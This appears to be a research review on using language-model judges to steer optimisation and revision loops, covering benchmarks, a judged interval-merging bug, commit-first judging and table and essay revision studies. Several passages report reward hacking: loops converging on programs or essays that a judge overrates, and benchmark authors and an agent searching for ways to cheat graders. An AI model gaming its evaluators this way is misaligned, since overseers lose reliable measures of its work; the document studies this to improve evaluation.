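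Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, asked when a reference-free judge could take over the decision to keep or reject an edit. They assume that such a judge in effect solves each problem itself and accepts an answer that matches its own. Let c be the chance that the judge's own answer is right, and k the number of possible answers. The judge accepts a correct answer with probability c. It accepts a wrong one when it makes the same mistake, which has probability (1 − c)/(k − 1) if its mistakes are spread evenly. The chance that it ranks a correct answer above a wrong one, counting ties as half, is then

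AUC = ½ × [1 + c − (1 − c)/(k − 1)].

On a question with four options, a judge that is right 70% of the time has an AUC of 0.80, and one that is right 25% of the time has an AUC of 0.50, no better than chance. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether a clause breaks a rule, the formula reduces to AUC = c. If the judge and the agent tend to make the same mistakes, as the models in Zhou's experiments did, the true AUC is lower. The formula covers only tasks with a single right answer and no rubric or outside evidence. A judge given the company's policy might do better.

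To test this, Chen and colleagues recorded a judge's scores during real optimisation runs while still using the correct answers to decide which edits to keep. The judge's scores were no better than chance on research mathematics but usable on factual questions and graduate-level science. In a further experiment, they used the judges to choose the edits instead. Judges that had failed the test accepted edits that made the agent worse. The one that had passed accepted no harmful edits, and its only mistakes were rejecting good ones, which is safer than accepting bad ones.

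The test needs questions with known answers. A judge's accuracy on a public benchmark is a poor substitute, because it overstated the judge's competence at the relevant task. A team without labels would still have to pay experts to answer a sample of its own cases before it could know whether to trust the judge. It would also need to repeat the comparison during the run, since the optimisation loop will produce outputs that the judge did not see at the start.

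## Selecting code by unit tests and a judge's score

Software is easier to check automatically than contract review, where no program can check the reasoning, but harder than the mathematics problems, where a short program can check every final answer. Unit tests run a piece of code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. They cover only part of what makes code good, and developers can add a judge to assess the rest. Using both seems safer than using a judge alone because the tests should keep the loop from drifting towards code that only looks right, but they can do this only for the behaviour they exercise.

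### What passing the tests leaves open

METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, studied whether code that passes tests would be accepted into a real project. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source projects that counts a problem as solved if the repaired code passes a set of tests. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project, reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models from 2024 and 2025, of which 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the passing changes, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency among reviewers.

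That adjustment was large. Without knowing who had written what, the maintainers also reviewed 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had accepted years before, and they approved only 68% of them. Some of the rejections of AI-written code were therefore a matter of taste. But besides poor style and disregard for a project's conventions, the maintainers found changes that broke other parts of the program and changes that did not fix the original problem, which the tests were meant to check. METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of better work, because they had a single attempt with no feedback.

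OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind, are broken. Some of its tests cover so little of the requested feature that an incomplete fix passes. Others reject valid solutions because they require details that the task never mentioned. A loop that optimises against tests that are too lenient can stop improving too early. If the tests are too strict, it discards good programs and keeps those that happen to match an arbitrary detail.

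### Grading the remaining qualities with a rubric

FrontierCode is a benchmark that tries to measure whether a project would accept the code, which is the standard METR's maintainers were applying. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) say their company, Cognition, built it with more than 20 open-source maintainers, each of whom spent over 40 hours on every task. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, used deterministic tests wherever it could and language models mostly for what tests cannot measure.

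| Quality | How FrontierCode grades it |
|---|---|
| Correct behaviour | Software runs tests; on open-ended tasks, a language model first adapts them to the names and wording of the submitted code |
| No damage to existing features, clean build and formatting | Software runs the project's own tools and looks for errors |
| Useful new tests | Software runs the agent's tests on the original, faulty code, where they must fail |
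| Restraint | Software limits which files may change and by how much; a language model sometimes checks where in a file the changes fall |
| Readability, design and conventions | A language model scores the change against written criteria |

One task shows why the last row needs a reader of some kind. The agent had to create a function called LOG_WARNING and use it for all of a program's warnings. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the function and the rest directly to the error output. The program prints the same text as it would if every line went through the function, so no test of its current behaviour can tell the two versions apart. But if someone later changes where LOG_WARNING sends its text, the first line of each of these warnings will be separated from the rest. The maintainer made this a blocker, a criterion that reduces the whole score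 to zero if the code fails it.

The grader's task here is easier than most judges' because the maintainer has already worked out what to look for. A judge with a general rubric has to identify the problem and rate how serious it is. Wahi found that such a judge could give 4 out of 5 to code that an expert rated 2.

Making the criteria this precise took repeated revision, and reviewers sent most tasks back for changes more than once. A designer can check unit tests on one solution at a time by seeing whether they class it correctly. Rubric scores vary by degree, so Lu and colleagues had to compare several solutions to the same task and check that the better ones scored higher. Each task's author imitated a lazy or dishonest programmer and tried to pass with an incomplete solution, which exposed criteria that were too lenient. The author then wrote a valid solution that differed from the reference,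 to expose criteria that were too rigid. Devin also searched for ways to cheat. Finally, the author wrote four solutions meant to score at different points between 0 and 100%.

The revisions continued after release. Version 1.1 gives zero to any run in which the agent consulted a web page containing the solution, according to *FrontierCode 1.1*, a description by the independent research group Epoch AI. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced new tasks with 43% more blockers. Many of them test for thoroughness, such as whether an agent that learns of a bug in one part of the code also fixes the same bug in a neighbouring part. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%, compared with 54.6% on version 1.1. Audits also found faults in the answer key. In 80% of the new tasks, the reference solution differs from the code that the project adopted, and in one case an auditing agent found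 a security hole in the adopted code.

All this work protects the rubrics against the tricks that the authors, reviewers and Devin found. FrontierCode runs each model a handful of times and averages the results, which gives little chance of exposing flaws in the criteria. A text-optimisation loop would try hundreds of versions against the same criteria. Few teams running such a loop can spend 40 hours of a maintainer's time on each task, so they are more likely to use a judge with a ready-made prompt.

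### Selection by the judge alone

Zhou tested how well a ready-made judge selects programs on its own. Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, wrote 16 solutions to each of 120 recent programming problems and judged them itself without seeing any tests. Hidden unit tests then provided an independent check. A solution taken at random passed the judge 47% of the time and the tests 27% of the time. When the judge chose among all 16, the chosen solution passed the judge about 88% of the time and the tests 29% of the time. The gap between the two pass rates grew from 20 to 59 percentage points, while the pass rate on the tests barely improved.

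Larger judges did better but did not solve the problem. With Qwen3-8B choosing from the same programs, the gap at 16 solutions was still 0.38. Given identical programs, judges from the Llama and Mistral families rejected too many under a strict prompt and accepted far too many under a lenient one. Using a panel of judges helped only partly, as in Zhou's mathematics experiments. Three judges from two families all accepted the same 16% of wrong programs, more than twice the share expected if their errors were independent.

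### Combining tests and judge in one score

In these runs the judge had no help from tests. The usual way to give it some is a weighted average. If T is the share of visible tests that a program passes, J is the judge's score from 0 to 1 and w is the weight on the judge, the score is

S = (1 − w)T + wJ.

The weight w on the judge's score is hard to choose. *Even with AI, Bijection Discovery is Still Hard* (2025) describes a search for new constructions in combinatorics with OpenEvolve, an open-source loop that rewrites programs. Software could check whether a program counted correctly, but a language model had to rate whether its method was mathematically interesting, and its ratings were inconsistent. When they had a low weight, degenerate programs kept scoring well. When they had a high weight, the search favoured programs that had been rated highly by luck. At equal weights, for example,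 a program that fails one test in ten outranks one that passes them all if the judge scores it 0.11 higher. The paper concludes that language models would be more useful as filters that remove cheating programs than as scorers.

Once the leading programs pass every visible test, T is 1 for all of them, and any two of their scores differ by w times the difference in the judge's scores. Their ranking therefore matches the judge's for any weight above zero, and from then on the loop optimises against the judge alone.

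Gozel tested this combination on four small programming tasks, each requiring a single function. A language model wrote eight candidate programs in each of twelve rounds, 96 in all, and the loop scored them with w = ½. The judge was G-Eval, a widely used judging method, as implemented in the open-source library DeepEval and configured as its documentation recommends. A second set of tests, hidden from both the loop and the judge, checked whether the programs were correct.

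Gozel treated a score of 0.8 as success. For a program that passes all the visible tests, the condition is

½ × 1 + ½ × J ≥ 0.8, so J ≥ 0.6.

Because the score is an average, a program that passes every visible test can reach 0.8 with only a moderate score from the judge. A program with full marks from the judge would also reach 0.8 after passing only 60% of the visible tests. FrontierCode's blockers prevent that second case, because good style there cannot make up for a failed test. They would have made no difference in Gozel's experiment, where every high-scoring wrong program passed every visible test.

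### A bug that earned full marks

One task was to merge intervals, such as bookings in a calendar. The function takes a list of start and end points and joins any intervals that overlap or touch. The loop settled on programs with a mistaken idea of touching. In its simplest form, the mistake is a single "+ 1" on line 4 of an otherwise standard function:

```
1  def merge(intervals):
2      merged = []
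3      for start, end in sorted(intervals):
4          if merged and start <= merged[-1][1] + 1:
5              merged[-1] = (merged[-1][0], max(merged[-1][1], end))
6          else:
7              merged.append((start, end))
8      return merged
```

Line 4 decides whether the next interval joins the previous one, whose end point is `merged[-1][1]`. With the input [(1, 2), (3, 4)], the function runs as follows:

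1. Line 3 sorts the list, which is already in order, and takes (1, 2). The merged list is still empty, so line 7 adds the interval unchanged.
2. Line 3 takes (3, 4). Line 4 compares its start, 3, with the previous end plus one, which is also 3. The condition holds.
3. Line 5 replaces (1, 2) with an interval from 1 to the larger of 2 and 4.
4. Line 8 returns [(1, 4)].

The point 2.5 lies between the two intervals, so they do not touch and the function should have returned them separately. In a calendar, this bug would mark a free hour as booked. Without the "+ 1", line 4 would compare 3 with 2, the condition would fail, and line 7 would add the second interval correctly.

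Most inputs give the same result with or without the "+ 1". Touching intervals, such as [(1, 2), (2, 3)], merge into [(1, 3)] either way, and intervals with a wide gap, such as [(1, 2), (5, 6)], stay separate. With whole numbers, the two versions differ only if one interval starts exactly one unit after the previous one ends. A developer could write a sensible-looking set of tests for overlapping, touching and distant intervals and never try that case.

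A careful reader of the code could still have caught the error, but the judge cited the faulty condition as a reason for a perfect score. The condition would be correct for merging page ranges, because pages 1–2 and pages 3–4 together cover pages 1–4 with nothing missing. Someone who understands "touching" in that sense will see the "+ 1" as a sign of care.

In one run, 90 of the 96 candidates scored well but failed the hidden tests, and in the other, 93 did. The loop is unlikely to have discovered such programs gradually. Even if all six exceptions in the first run and all three in the second came from the opening round of eight, that round still produced at least two high-scoring programs that failed the hidden tests in the first run and five in the second. The proposer tended to write faulty programs from the beginning, and the judge's scores did not steer the loop away from them.

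The blind spot came from the visible tests, which would have let the same programs through without a judge. However, developers add a judge to catch faults that the tests miss, and here its score seemed to confirm that the programs worked even though a relevant test was missing.

### Commit-first judging helps on one task and backfires on another

Gozel then repeated the runs with commit-first judging, which had cut the false-positive rate to 0.012 in Zhou's mathematics experiments. On interval merging, the number of high-scoring candidates that failed the hidden tests fell to 0 of 96 in both runs.

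A second task was to write a function that converts text such as "1h 30m" into an amount of time. The ordinary judge had been less of a problem here, with 37 and 41 high-scoring failures out of 96. Commit-first judging raised these counts to 50 and 75. The judge's own solution was wrong, and in one of the two runs the candidates converged on it.

Suppose the specification defines "1:30" as a minute and a half, but the judge's solution treats it as an hour and a half. A candidate that follows the specification scores lower than one that repeats the judge's error, whereas an ordinary judge might have accepted either. Commit-first judging stops the candidate's answer from influencing the judge, but the loop then optimises for agreement with the judge's answer. If that answer is wrong, the loop favours candidates that make the same mistake.

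The formula from Chen and colleagues can describe both tasks with one change. It assumes that the judge's mistakes are spread evenly over a fixed number of possible answers, which does not suit programs. If m is instead the chance that a wrong solution from the judge matches a wrong candidate, and c is again the chance that the judge's solution is right, the formula becomes

AUC = ½ × [1 + c − (1 − c)m].

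If c is zero, this equals ½ × (1 − m), which is never better than chance and is worse whenever the judge and a candidate share a mistake. If c is one third, the judge is still useful as long as m is below one half. The loop also changes m, because a candidate that shares the judge's most frequent mistake scores well and the next candidates are derived from it, so a judge that was marginally useful in the first round could be harmful by the twelfth.

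Zhou had already found that commit-first judging could widen the gap on programming problems. With 16 solutions to choose from, it increased the gap from 0.59 to 0.64 for the Qwen3-1.7B judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. For the stronger Qwen3-8B judge, it reduced the gap from 0.38 to 0.23, which is still substantial.

Comparing programs is also harder than comparing numbers, because two correct programs rarely have the same text. A judge that has committed to a solution must still decide whether the candidate would behave the same way. One alternative is to run both programs on many generated inputs and compare the outputs. On the interval task, a correct committed solution and a candidate with the "+ 1" would give different outputs for any generated list containing a gap of one. This makes the comparison reliable, but it cannot correct a committed solution that is wrong.

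### Having the judge sit the test first

Commit-first judging depends heavily on whether the judge can do the task, so Gozel recommends testing that ability before the loop starts. The developer asks the judge to solve the task several times and runs its solutions against tests it has never seen. This costs pennies, a tiny fraction of the price of a long run.

Gozel gave two judges from the same model family three attempts to solve each task. On interval merging, the larger and more expensive judge succeeded once and the smaller one all three times. The larger judge's failed solutions contained variants of the same misunderstanding about touching intervals, which explains why it praised the faulty line. When the smaller judge scored candidates the ordinary way, without committing first, the loop did not exploit it as it had the larger one. Neither judge solved duration parsing, the task on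 which commit-first judging backfired.

Gozel concludes that a judge's reliability depends on the particular task and not on how powerful the model is. This is compatible with Zhou's finding that commit-first judging helped every judge except the smallest, although the two seem to conflict. Zhou averaged over 120 problems, and larger models solve more problems on average. A developer running a loop on one function has only one problem, and the larger model may be the one with the misconception about it.

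Three attempts are too few to say much about either judge. If the two judges were equally good at merging intervals, a split at least this favourable to the smaller one would occur by chance one time in five. A judge that solves a task 63% of the time will fail three attempts in a row about one time in twenty, and one that solves it 37% of the time will succeed three times in a row equally often. Twenty successes out of twenty would put the true rate above roughly 86% by the same one-in-twenty standard, and twenty attempts at a small function take little compute.

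The larger judge solved interval merging in only one of three attempts, yet commit-first judging with this judge let no wrong program through in 192 candidates. Zhou's limit on the false-positive rate, one minus the judge's solving rate, would have allowed up to two thirds of the wrong programs to pass. The judge's wrong solutions may have differed enough from the candidates' wrong solutions to prevent a match, which corresponds to a low m in the formula. The judge may also have solved the task more often during the runs than in the separate test. The explanation is uncertain because Gozel had not yet begun recording the judge's committed solutions when the first of these runs took place. The count also includes only wrong programs that scored well, so a judge that rejected everything would produce a zero too.

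The advance test requires a few hidden tests for the task. A developer who keeps them out of the loop can use them twice, first to check the judge and later to check the program that the loop returns. Putting them in the loop would improve the score, but the developer would then have no independent tests left to reveal the next gap.

Having the judge solve a task and running tests on its solution doesn't show whether it can assess qualities such as readability. The calibration step in FrontierCode suggests an alternative. A developer could write a few versions of the same function that clearly differ in quality, then check whether the judge ranks them correctly. Including a tidy version that is wrong and a clumsy version that is right would show whether presentation sways the judge. This is weaker evidence than a solved task because it covers only a handful of examples that a person thought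 of.

### Evidence from four tasks, and the defaults that developers copy

Exploitation appeared on two of Gozel's four tasks. On the other two, the proposer wrote correct programs, so the judge had no wrong ones to accept. Zhou's upper bound on the gap predicts this, because it falls to zero as accuracy approaches 100%. Current models write most small functions correctly, and a lenient judge does no harm on those.

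The counts out of 96 make the experiment look larger than it is, because later candidates descend from earlier ones and a single early mistake can account for dozens of failures. The main comparisons rest on two runs each. The runs with the smaller judge, and those of commit-first judging on the two easy tasks, were not repeated. All the judges came from one family, and a single model wrote all the programs. Gozel therefore says only that commit-first judging can lock in a judge's error, not that it usually will. The tasks are also far smaller than most real software, and Gozel cites earlier work in which the gap between visible and hidden test results grew with code size, though the trend was weak.

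Gozel compared the thirteen hidden checks with the task specifications and found that two checks required behaviour the specifications did not. A program could fail either check and still be good. OpenAI found the same fault in parts of SWE-bench Pro. Gozel published every candidate's score and a script that recounts the results with and without the two checks, so readers can see how much the results depend on them.

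In the same study, Gozel audited the judge prompts that come with eight widely used evaluation frameworks, the software libraries from which developers usually take their judges. None of the 24 default configurations used commit-first judging. Nine used a variant that had been ineffective in earlier measurements. Gozel traced all nine to a single prompt by a typing error they shared. As with Zhou's recomputing judge, a prompt can appear to include the defence but provide little protection.

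The audit covers only the default prompts, and its findings may not apply to the edited versions that many teams use. Gozel is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators and so has a commercial interest in showing that existing ones fall short. Before publication, Gozel checked the audit's written criteria against the sources they cited, found that five of fifteen claims were wrong or too broad, and corrected them. Each verdict identifies the exact file and software version, so others can easily verify it.

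Switching all 24 defaults to commit-first judging would not be an obvious improvement. A default prompt has to work for tasks its developers have never seen, and committing first can increase the damage when the judge cannot do the task, as it did in the duration-parsing runs. A framework could instead offer the advance test as a standard step and recommend commit-first judging only for judges that pass it.

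## Revising one output repeatedly from a judge's feedback

Most of the loops described so far search for a prompt that works on many inputs. A revision loop works on a single output, such as one essay or one table. A judge criticises the draft, a model revises it, and the judge evaluates the new version. After a fixed number of rounds, the user receives either the highest-scoring version or the last one. Nothing carries over to the next document, so the loop would have to rediscover any exploit each time. However, the revising model receives the judge's specific criticisms of the text.

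### Essays that pleased the judge more than the readers

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) gave an early demonstration using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The same model acted as both author and judge, revising 23 real college application essays over five rounds. The judge scored grammar, depth, detail and style from 1 to 10, gave an overall score and suggested improvements. Paid readers with a background in the humanities then graded every version against the same rubric, with three readers for each version and no reader seeing two versions of the same essay.

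With GPT-3.5, the judge and the readers gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then climbed well above the readers', which fell in the last round. Grammar and punctuation were the only criteria on which both sets of scores kept rising. On the others, the readers' scores either showed no improvement after the first revision or declined in the last few. GPT-4 also scored its own revisions too highly, but the readers' scores for those revisions were rising by the end.

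One of the published examples is an essay about leading a school choral speaking team. The judge's feedback was that the essay needed deeper reflection. The author model changed some wording in the opening paragraph and added two sentences at the end to say that the experience had shaped the writer's understanding of leadership. The judge raised its score for depth from 7 to 9. In the next round the author model returned the same text, and the judge lowered its score for detail from 9 to 7. Small edits were enough to satisfy the judge's comment, and a score also moved by two points when the text had not changed.

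Pan and colleagues also had the same model score each essay without seeing the earlier rounds. These scores stayed close to the readers', so the inflation depended on the judge seeing that history. Scoring with a fresh copy of the judge would have been an easy way to detect the inflation here. It would not have been enough in Zhou's self-play experiments, where the untrained judge also accepted the later wrong answers.

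The inflation was clear when author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, but not statistically significant when one saw more than the other. The researchers suspect that a shared history leads both roles to misread the rubric in the same way. However, with only 23 essays in each arrangement, a real gap could easily have gone undetected.

### Tables that got worse with revision

Essay quality is partly a matter of taste, so when a judge and readers disagree, it is hard to tell which is wrong. Kim (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, chose a task with a reference answer, which was to turn a picture of a table into HTML, the code used for web pages. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite wrote a first version from the picture. The same model then judged the code against the picture, giving a score from 0 to 100 and listing up to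 five errors, and used the list to write the next version. Each table went through eight iterations, including the first draft, and the model never saw the reference answer, either as writer or as judge.

The independent check was TEDS, a metric that treats a table as a tree of rows and cells and scores it from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning that fewer edits are needed to turn the output into the reference. On 476 tables from company reports (the FinTabNet dataset), average TEDS fell from 0.792 to 0.772. Of these tables, 42% got worse and 24% got better, and 12% of the total lost more than 0.10. On 272 tables from a wider mix of documents (OmniDocBench), the average rose by 0.002, which is within the noise, although 26% of the tables got worse and 21% got better.

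Better versions did exist among the eight. The table shows how much a user would have gained or lost, relative to the first draft, under different rules for choosing a version.

| Version returned | FinTabNet | OmniDocBench |
|---|---|---|
| Last | −0.020 | +0.002 |
| Random | −0.014 | +0.003 |
| Judge's favourite, latest if tied | −0.018 | +0.005 |
| Judge's favourite, earliest if tied | −0.006 | +0.007 |
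| Best by TEDS | +0.019 | +0.026 |

On FinTabNet, keeping the first draft would have given a better result than following the judge. On OmniDocBench, picking the output the judge ranked highest achieved at most 28% of the available gain.

The judge gave equal scores to 49.1% of pairs of differing versions on FinTabNet and 37.5% on OmniDocBench. Even among pairs at least 0.05 apart in TEDS, 42% and 24% tied, respectively. The rule for breaking ties therefore had a large effect on the result. Taking the earliest tied version beat a random choice on FinTabNet, but quality there tended to fall from round to round, so a rule that favours early versions would beat a random choice even if the judge's scores were unrelated to quality.

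GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4 nano gave finer scores, tying on only 13% and 6% of differing pairs respectively, but their rankings had no useful relation to TEDS. When Kim had the original judge score the same outputs three times, all three scores matched in only 69% of cases. The judge agreed with TEDS 48% to 49% of the time when it compared versions in pairs.

A more cautious rule accepted a revision only if it beat the current version by at least 20 points. On OmniDocBench this rule gained 0.012, or 44% of the available gain, although Kim chose the 20-point margin after seeing the results. On FinTabNet the same rule changed only 12 tables and did not improve the average.

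### Agreement across a dataset and choices within one input

A judge can look much better than this on a standard validation test. Developers usually collect outputs for many inputs, have people or a trusted metric score them, and calculate the correlation between those scores and the judge's. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) shows why that correlation can mislead anyone who uses the judge to choose between answers to the same request.

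Suppose a judge scores three answers to each of two requests, one easy and one hard. The easy request's answers have true qualities of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80, and the hard one's have 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30. If the judge gives every easy answer 90 and every hard answer 40, its scores correlate with quality at 0.99 over the six answers but can't help choose among the three answers to either request. If it instead ranks each set backwards, scoring the easy answers 88, 90 and 92 and the hard ones 38, 40 and 42, the correlation is still 0.97. Both correlations are high because nearly all the variation in this example is between the requests, but a loop that revises one output only compares answers to the same request.

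Landesberg measured the effect on 5,000 real chatbot requests, each with four answers from Llama models, using GPT-5 as the judge. About 81% of the variation in the answers' reference scores lay between requests. The judge's scores correlated with the reference at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 once differences between requests were removed. To express what this means for best-of-n selection, the study uses a recovery rate:

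recovery = (quality of the judge's choice − quality of a random choice) / (quality of the best choice − quality of a random choice).

The judge recovered 21% of the possible gain. It picked the best of the four answers 32% of the time, compared with about 25% by chance. Ties were again common, occurring in 67% of pairs. If four answers have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68 and the judge ties them all, the expected quality of the choice is 0.74, the same as with no judge.

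Easy comparisons can hide a judge's weakness on hard ones. When Landesberg added one deliberately bad answer per request, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, but the judge was no better at separating the four serious candidates. Successive revisions of one table are hard to compare because they often differ in only a few cells.

Kim's judge did about as well as Landesberg's when measured in the same way. When ties went to the earliest version, it recovered 24% on FinTabNet and 19% on OmniDocBench of the gain from choosing the best version over a random one. But a user who is revising an output already has a first draft. On FinTabNet the average version was worse than that draft, and the judge's picks were still worse than it on average.

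In Landesberg's study, recovery rose from 21% to 61% when the judge chose the better of two answers instead of scoring each alone. That comparison used 7,000 pairs, including 500 in which one answer was deliberately unhelpful. When the judge had to find the best of four answers, scoring worked better than comparing every pair. GPT-4.1 mini recovered 26% by scoring and 12% by pairwise comparison, and GPT-5 recovered 80% and 69%. These tests covered only 100 and 40 requests. Together with Kim's result, these findings suggest that pairwise comparison can reveal a preference that is lost in coarse scores, but only if the judge's preference is sound. Pairwise judging mostly helped when Wu and colleagues used it to choose between prompts, where each choice drew on many questions.

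Some judges are much better at this. On a sample of 500 requests, GPT-5.2 had a within-request correlation of 0.70 and recovered 69% of the gain, while Llama 3.3 70B recovered 19%. Judges ranked in nearly the same order by within-request correlation as by recovery, so this correlation is the one developers should measure. Measuring it requires several answers to the same input, each with a trusted score.

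### Damage without any criticism

The judge's weakness explains why Kim's loop failed to find the better versions, but not why the average version got worse. The writer may have been following bad criticism. To test this, Kim ran the loop on FinTabNet again without the judge's list of errors. The writer saw the picture, its previous version and a general request to improve it. On the 99 tables that finished both runs, average TEDS fell by 0.012 both with and without the criticism.

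The criticism still affected individual tables. The writer changed something in 46% of revisions with criticism, compared with 16% without it, and the extra changes moved TEDS for a typical table up or down by about 0.04. Criticism raised TEDS by an average of 0.036 on the 25 tables with the most room for improvement and lowered it by an average of 0.012 on the other 74. These effects cancelled out, but nobody could have sorted the tables into the two groups without the reference.

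Most of the damage came from rewriting structure that was already correct. Kim tried telling the model to keep the previous version unless the picture clearly showed a mistake, and not to change rows, columns or merged cells unnecessarily. The table shows the share of the 99 FinTabNet tables whose scores fell by more than 0.10, with the average change in brackets.

| | No criticism | Judge's criticism |
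|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request to improve | 8.1% (−0.012) | 11.1% (−0.012) |
| Instruction to preserve structure | 1.0% (−0.001) | 12.1% (−0.011) |

The instruction to wait for clear evidence prevented most of the severe losses when the writer received no criticism, but none of them when it did. A writer given a list of supposed errors evidently treats the list as clear evidence. This comparison was exploratory, and on OmniDocBench the instruction seemed to help a little even with criticism.

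Kim then repeated the two conditions without criticism on all the tables, starting both from the same first drafts and fixing the analysis in advance. Severe losses on FinTabNet fell from 3.6% to 0.8%, a difference that chance is unlikely to explain (p = 0.002). On OmniDocBench they fell from 2.2% to 0.7% (six tables to two), which could be chance. Average quality did not improve on either dataset, and the instruction reduced severe losses mainly by making the loop revise less.

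The average loss was less stable. In later runs of the ordinary loop without criticism, it shrank to 0.003 or disappeared, and Kim could not establish why. It also depended on which model was writing. With the same judge and 100 tables, Claude Haiku 4.5 started at 0.57 and gained 0.09, while Kimi K2.6 started at 0.86 and lost 0.06. Revision has more to repair and less to damage when the first draft is poor. The scores of four other models changed by 0.015 or less.

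TEDS also penalises some changes that a reader might not mind, though no human readers compared the tables. The FinTabNet reference often puts a section label in an ordinary cell of the first column. The judge called this an error that obscured the hierarchy, and the writer turned the label into a heading across the whole table. When Kim checked 48 of the judge's complaints, 34 conflicted with the reference. Of these, 28 were disagreements about conventions like this one, and only 4 described something that was not in the picture. Kim points out that scores also fell on a version of TEDS that ignores the text in the cells, so the structure had changed. But that version uses the same reference and would penalise the same headings.

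Other experiments found that revision damaged documents even with no judge involved. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, gave models pairs of opposite edits, such as splitting an accounting ledger by category and then merging it back. A perfect model would restore the original. After twenty edits, three leading models of early 2026 (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4) had corrupted 25% of the content on average. The best of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, kept 97% after two edits and 81% after all twenty, so a short trial would have made it look safe. These edits were far more drastic than polishing a draft, and most models handled Python code without loss, so the 25% figure is a poor guide to how much damage other kinds of repeated revision would do.

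A model's own earlier mistakes can also mislead it. *Contextual Drag* (2026) reports that GPT-OSS-20B became less accurate as it kept refining its own answers, while a majority vote over independent attempts became more accurate. In the independent attempts, the model had no flawed draft to copy from.

### Three failures with different remedies

A revision loop may end with a worse output for any of three reasons. The first is a weak signal, where the judge's scores contain too little information to rank the versions. The second is harmful revision, where rewriting damages good work, whether or not the judge contributes. The third is exploitation, where the loop produces versions that the judge consistently overrates. These problems can occur together, but each has its own test.

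A developer can test for a weak signal by having the judge choose from a fixed set of versions and comparing its choices with random ones. They can test for harmful revision by running the loop without the judge's comments. Both tests need a trusted score for a sample of outputs. By these tests, Kim's loop had both problems.

The evidence for exploitation in that loop is slight. The judge scored about 80% of all versions at 95 or more, which left little room for scores to rise, and the average loss was just as large without the judge's comments. The judge's rankings were also inconsistent, so there was little to exploit. The full-width headings come closer to exploitation because the judge had a steady preference that the writer could satisfy. The GPT-3.5 essays are a clearer case because the judge's scores rose while the readers' scores stalled or fell.

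Repeated revision can also lower quality in a way that shows in a judge's scores. *Agentic Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Agentic XAI) Approach To Explore Better Explanation* (2025) tracked advice for Japanese rice growers through ten rounds of revision. Language-model raters gave it 4.78 at the start, 6.21 after the fourth round and 5.18 after the tenth. Crop scientists' ratings also rose early and then fell. Keeping the highest-scoring version would have avoided most of the loss.

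That remedy fails against exploitation, where the highest-scoring version may be the most overrated. It also does little when the signal is weak, and averaging repeated scores helps only slightly. When Landesberg averaged five scores per answer, the share of requests with a tie for first place fell from 99% to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48% to 51%. In many of the ties, the judge had lacked the knowledge to identify the best answer. Using a stronger judge or keeping the first draft would help more.

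A rising score may also reflect real improvement. In *AppliedScientist* (2026), a system revised 30 research papers using an AI reviewer's comments, and the reviewer's average score rose from 5.37 to 6.53. A second AI reviewer's scores also rose, which *AppliedScientist* presents as evidence of real gains. That agreement makes it less likely that a quirk of the first reviewer explains the rise, but both reviewers may be swayed by the same kind of polish, as Zhou's judges were. The 6.53 average also uses each paper's best-scoring revision, so the winner's curse may account for part of the increase.

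### Criticism from a judge that cannot see the task

Kim's judge had access to the picture, but many deployed judges don't have access to everything an output must be consistent with. For example, a judge that reads a chatbot's reply and the user's question may never see the company's instructions to the chatbot. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) tested what happens when a model revises its work using feedback from such a judge.

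The main experiment used IFEval, a set of prompts with requirements that a program can check. Two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B, wrote 1,080 responses covering 1,664 requirements and then revised them once. The revising model always had the full instructions, and only the feedback differed across four conditions. In the first, the feedback came from a "blind" judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which received only the response. In the second, it came from an informed judge, the same model, which also received the instructions. In the third, the revising model received only a request to revise. In the fourth, it received the checking program's list of failed requirements.

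The researchers repeated the experiment with Llama on GSM8K and on HaluEval QA, a set of factual questions with supporting passages. On GSM8K, the blind judge saw the solution but not the problem. On HaluEval QA, it saw the question and answer but not the passage.

| After one revision | IFEval: requirements met | HaluEval QA: answers correct | GSM8K: solutions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revising | 84% | 77% | 88% |
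| Blind judge's criticism | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Informed judge's criticism | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Request to revise only | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Program's verdict | 90% | 81% | 91% |

On IFEval, the blind judge's advice was much worse than no advice. Revisions repaired a similar number of failed requirements in both cases, 90 with the blind judge and 98 with the bare request. But the blind judge's advice led the model to break 331 requirements that it had already met, compared with 56 with the bare request. For example, a judge that does not know the user asked for a reply entirely in lower case will object to the missing capitals. In 185 of the 331 cases, the judge had flagged the requirement that the model then broke. The other 146 were side effects of edits made for other reasons, the same kind of damage that Kim found.

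Further rounds made the responses worse. On a subset of 300 responses, the share of requirements met fell from 85% to 73%, 71% and finally 68% with the blind judge's feedback. When the model was only asked repeatedly to revise, the share ended at 90%. The judge's wrong criticism led to harmful revisions. This can happen without the judge's score rising, so the results do not show whether the model also learned to please the judge.

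Kumar and colleagues also tested a less extreme, more realistic condition than hiding the whole task. The judge saw the user's request without its requirements on format, length and wording, as if those were in a separate system prompt. One revision based on the judge's feedback lowered the share of requirements met by 8 percentage points, while a bare request to revise raised it by 6. The drop was almost the same in two repeat runs.

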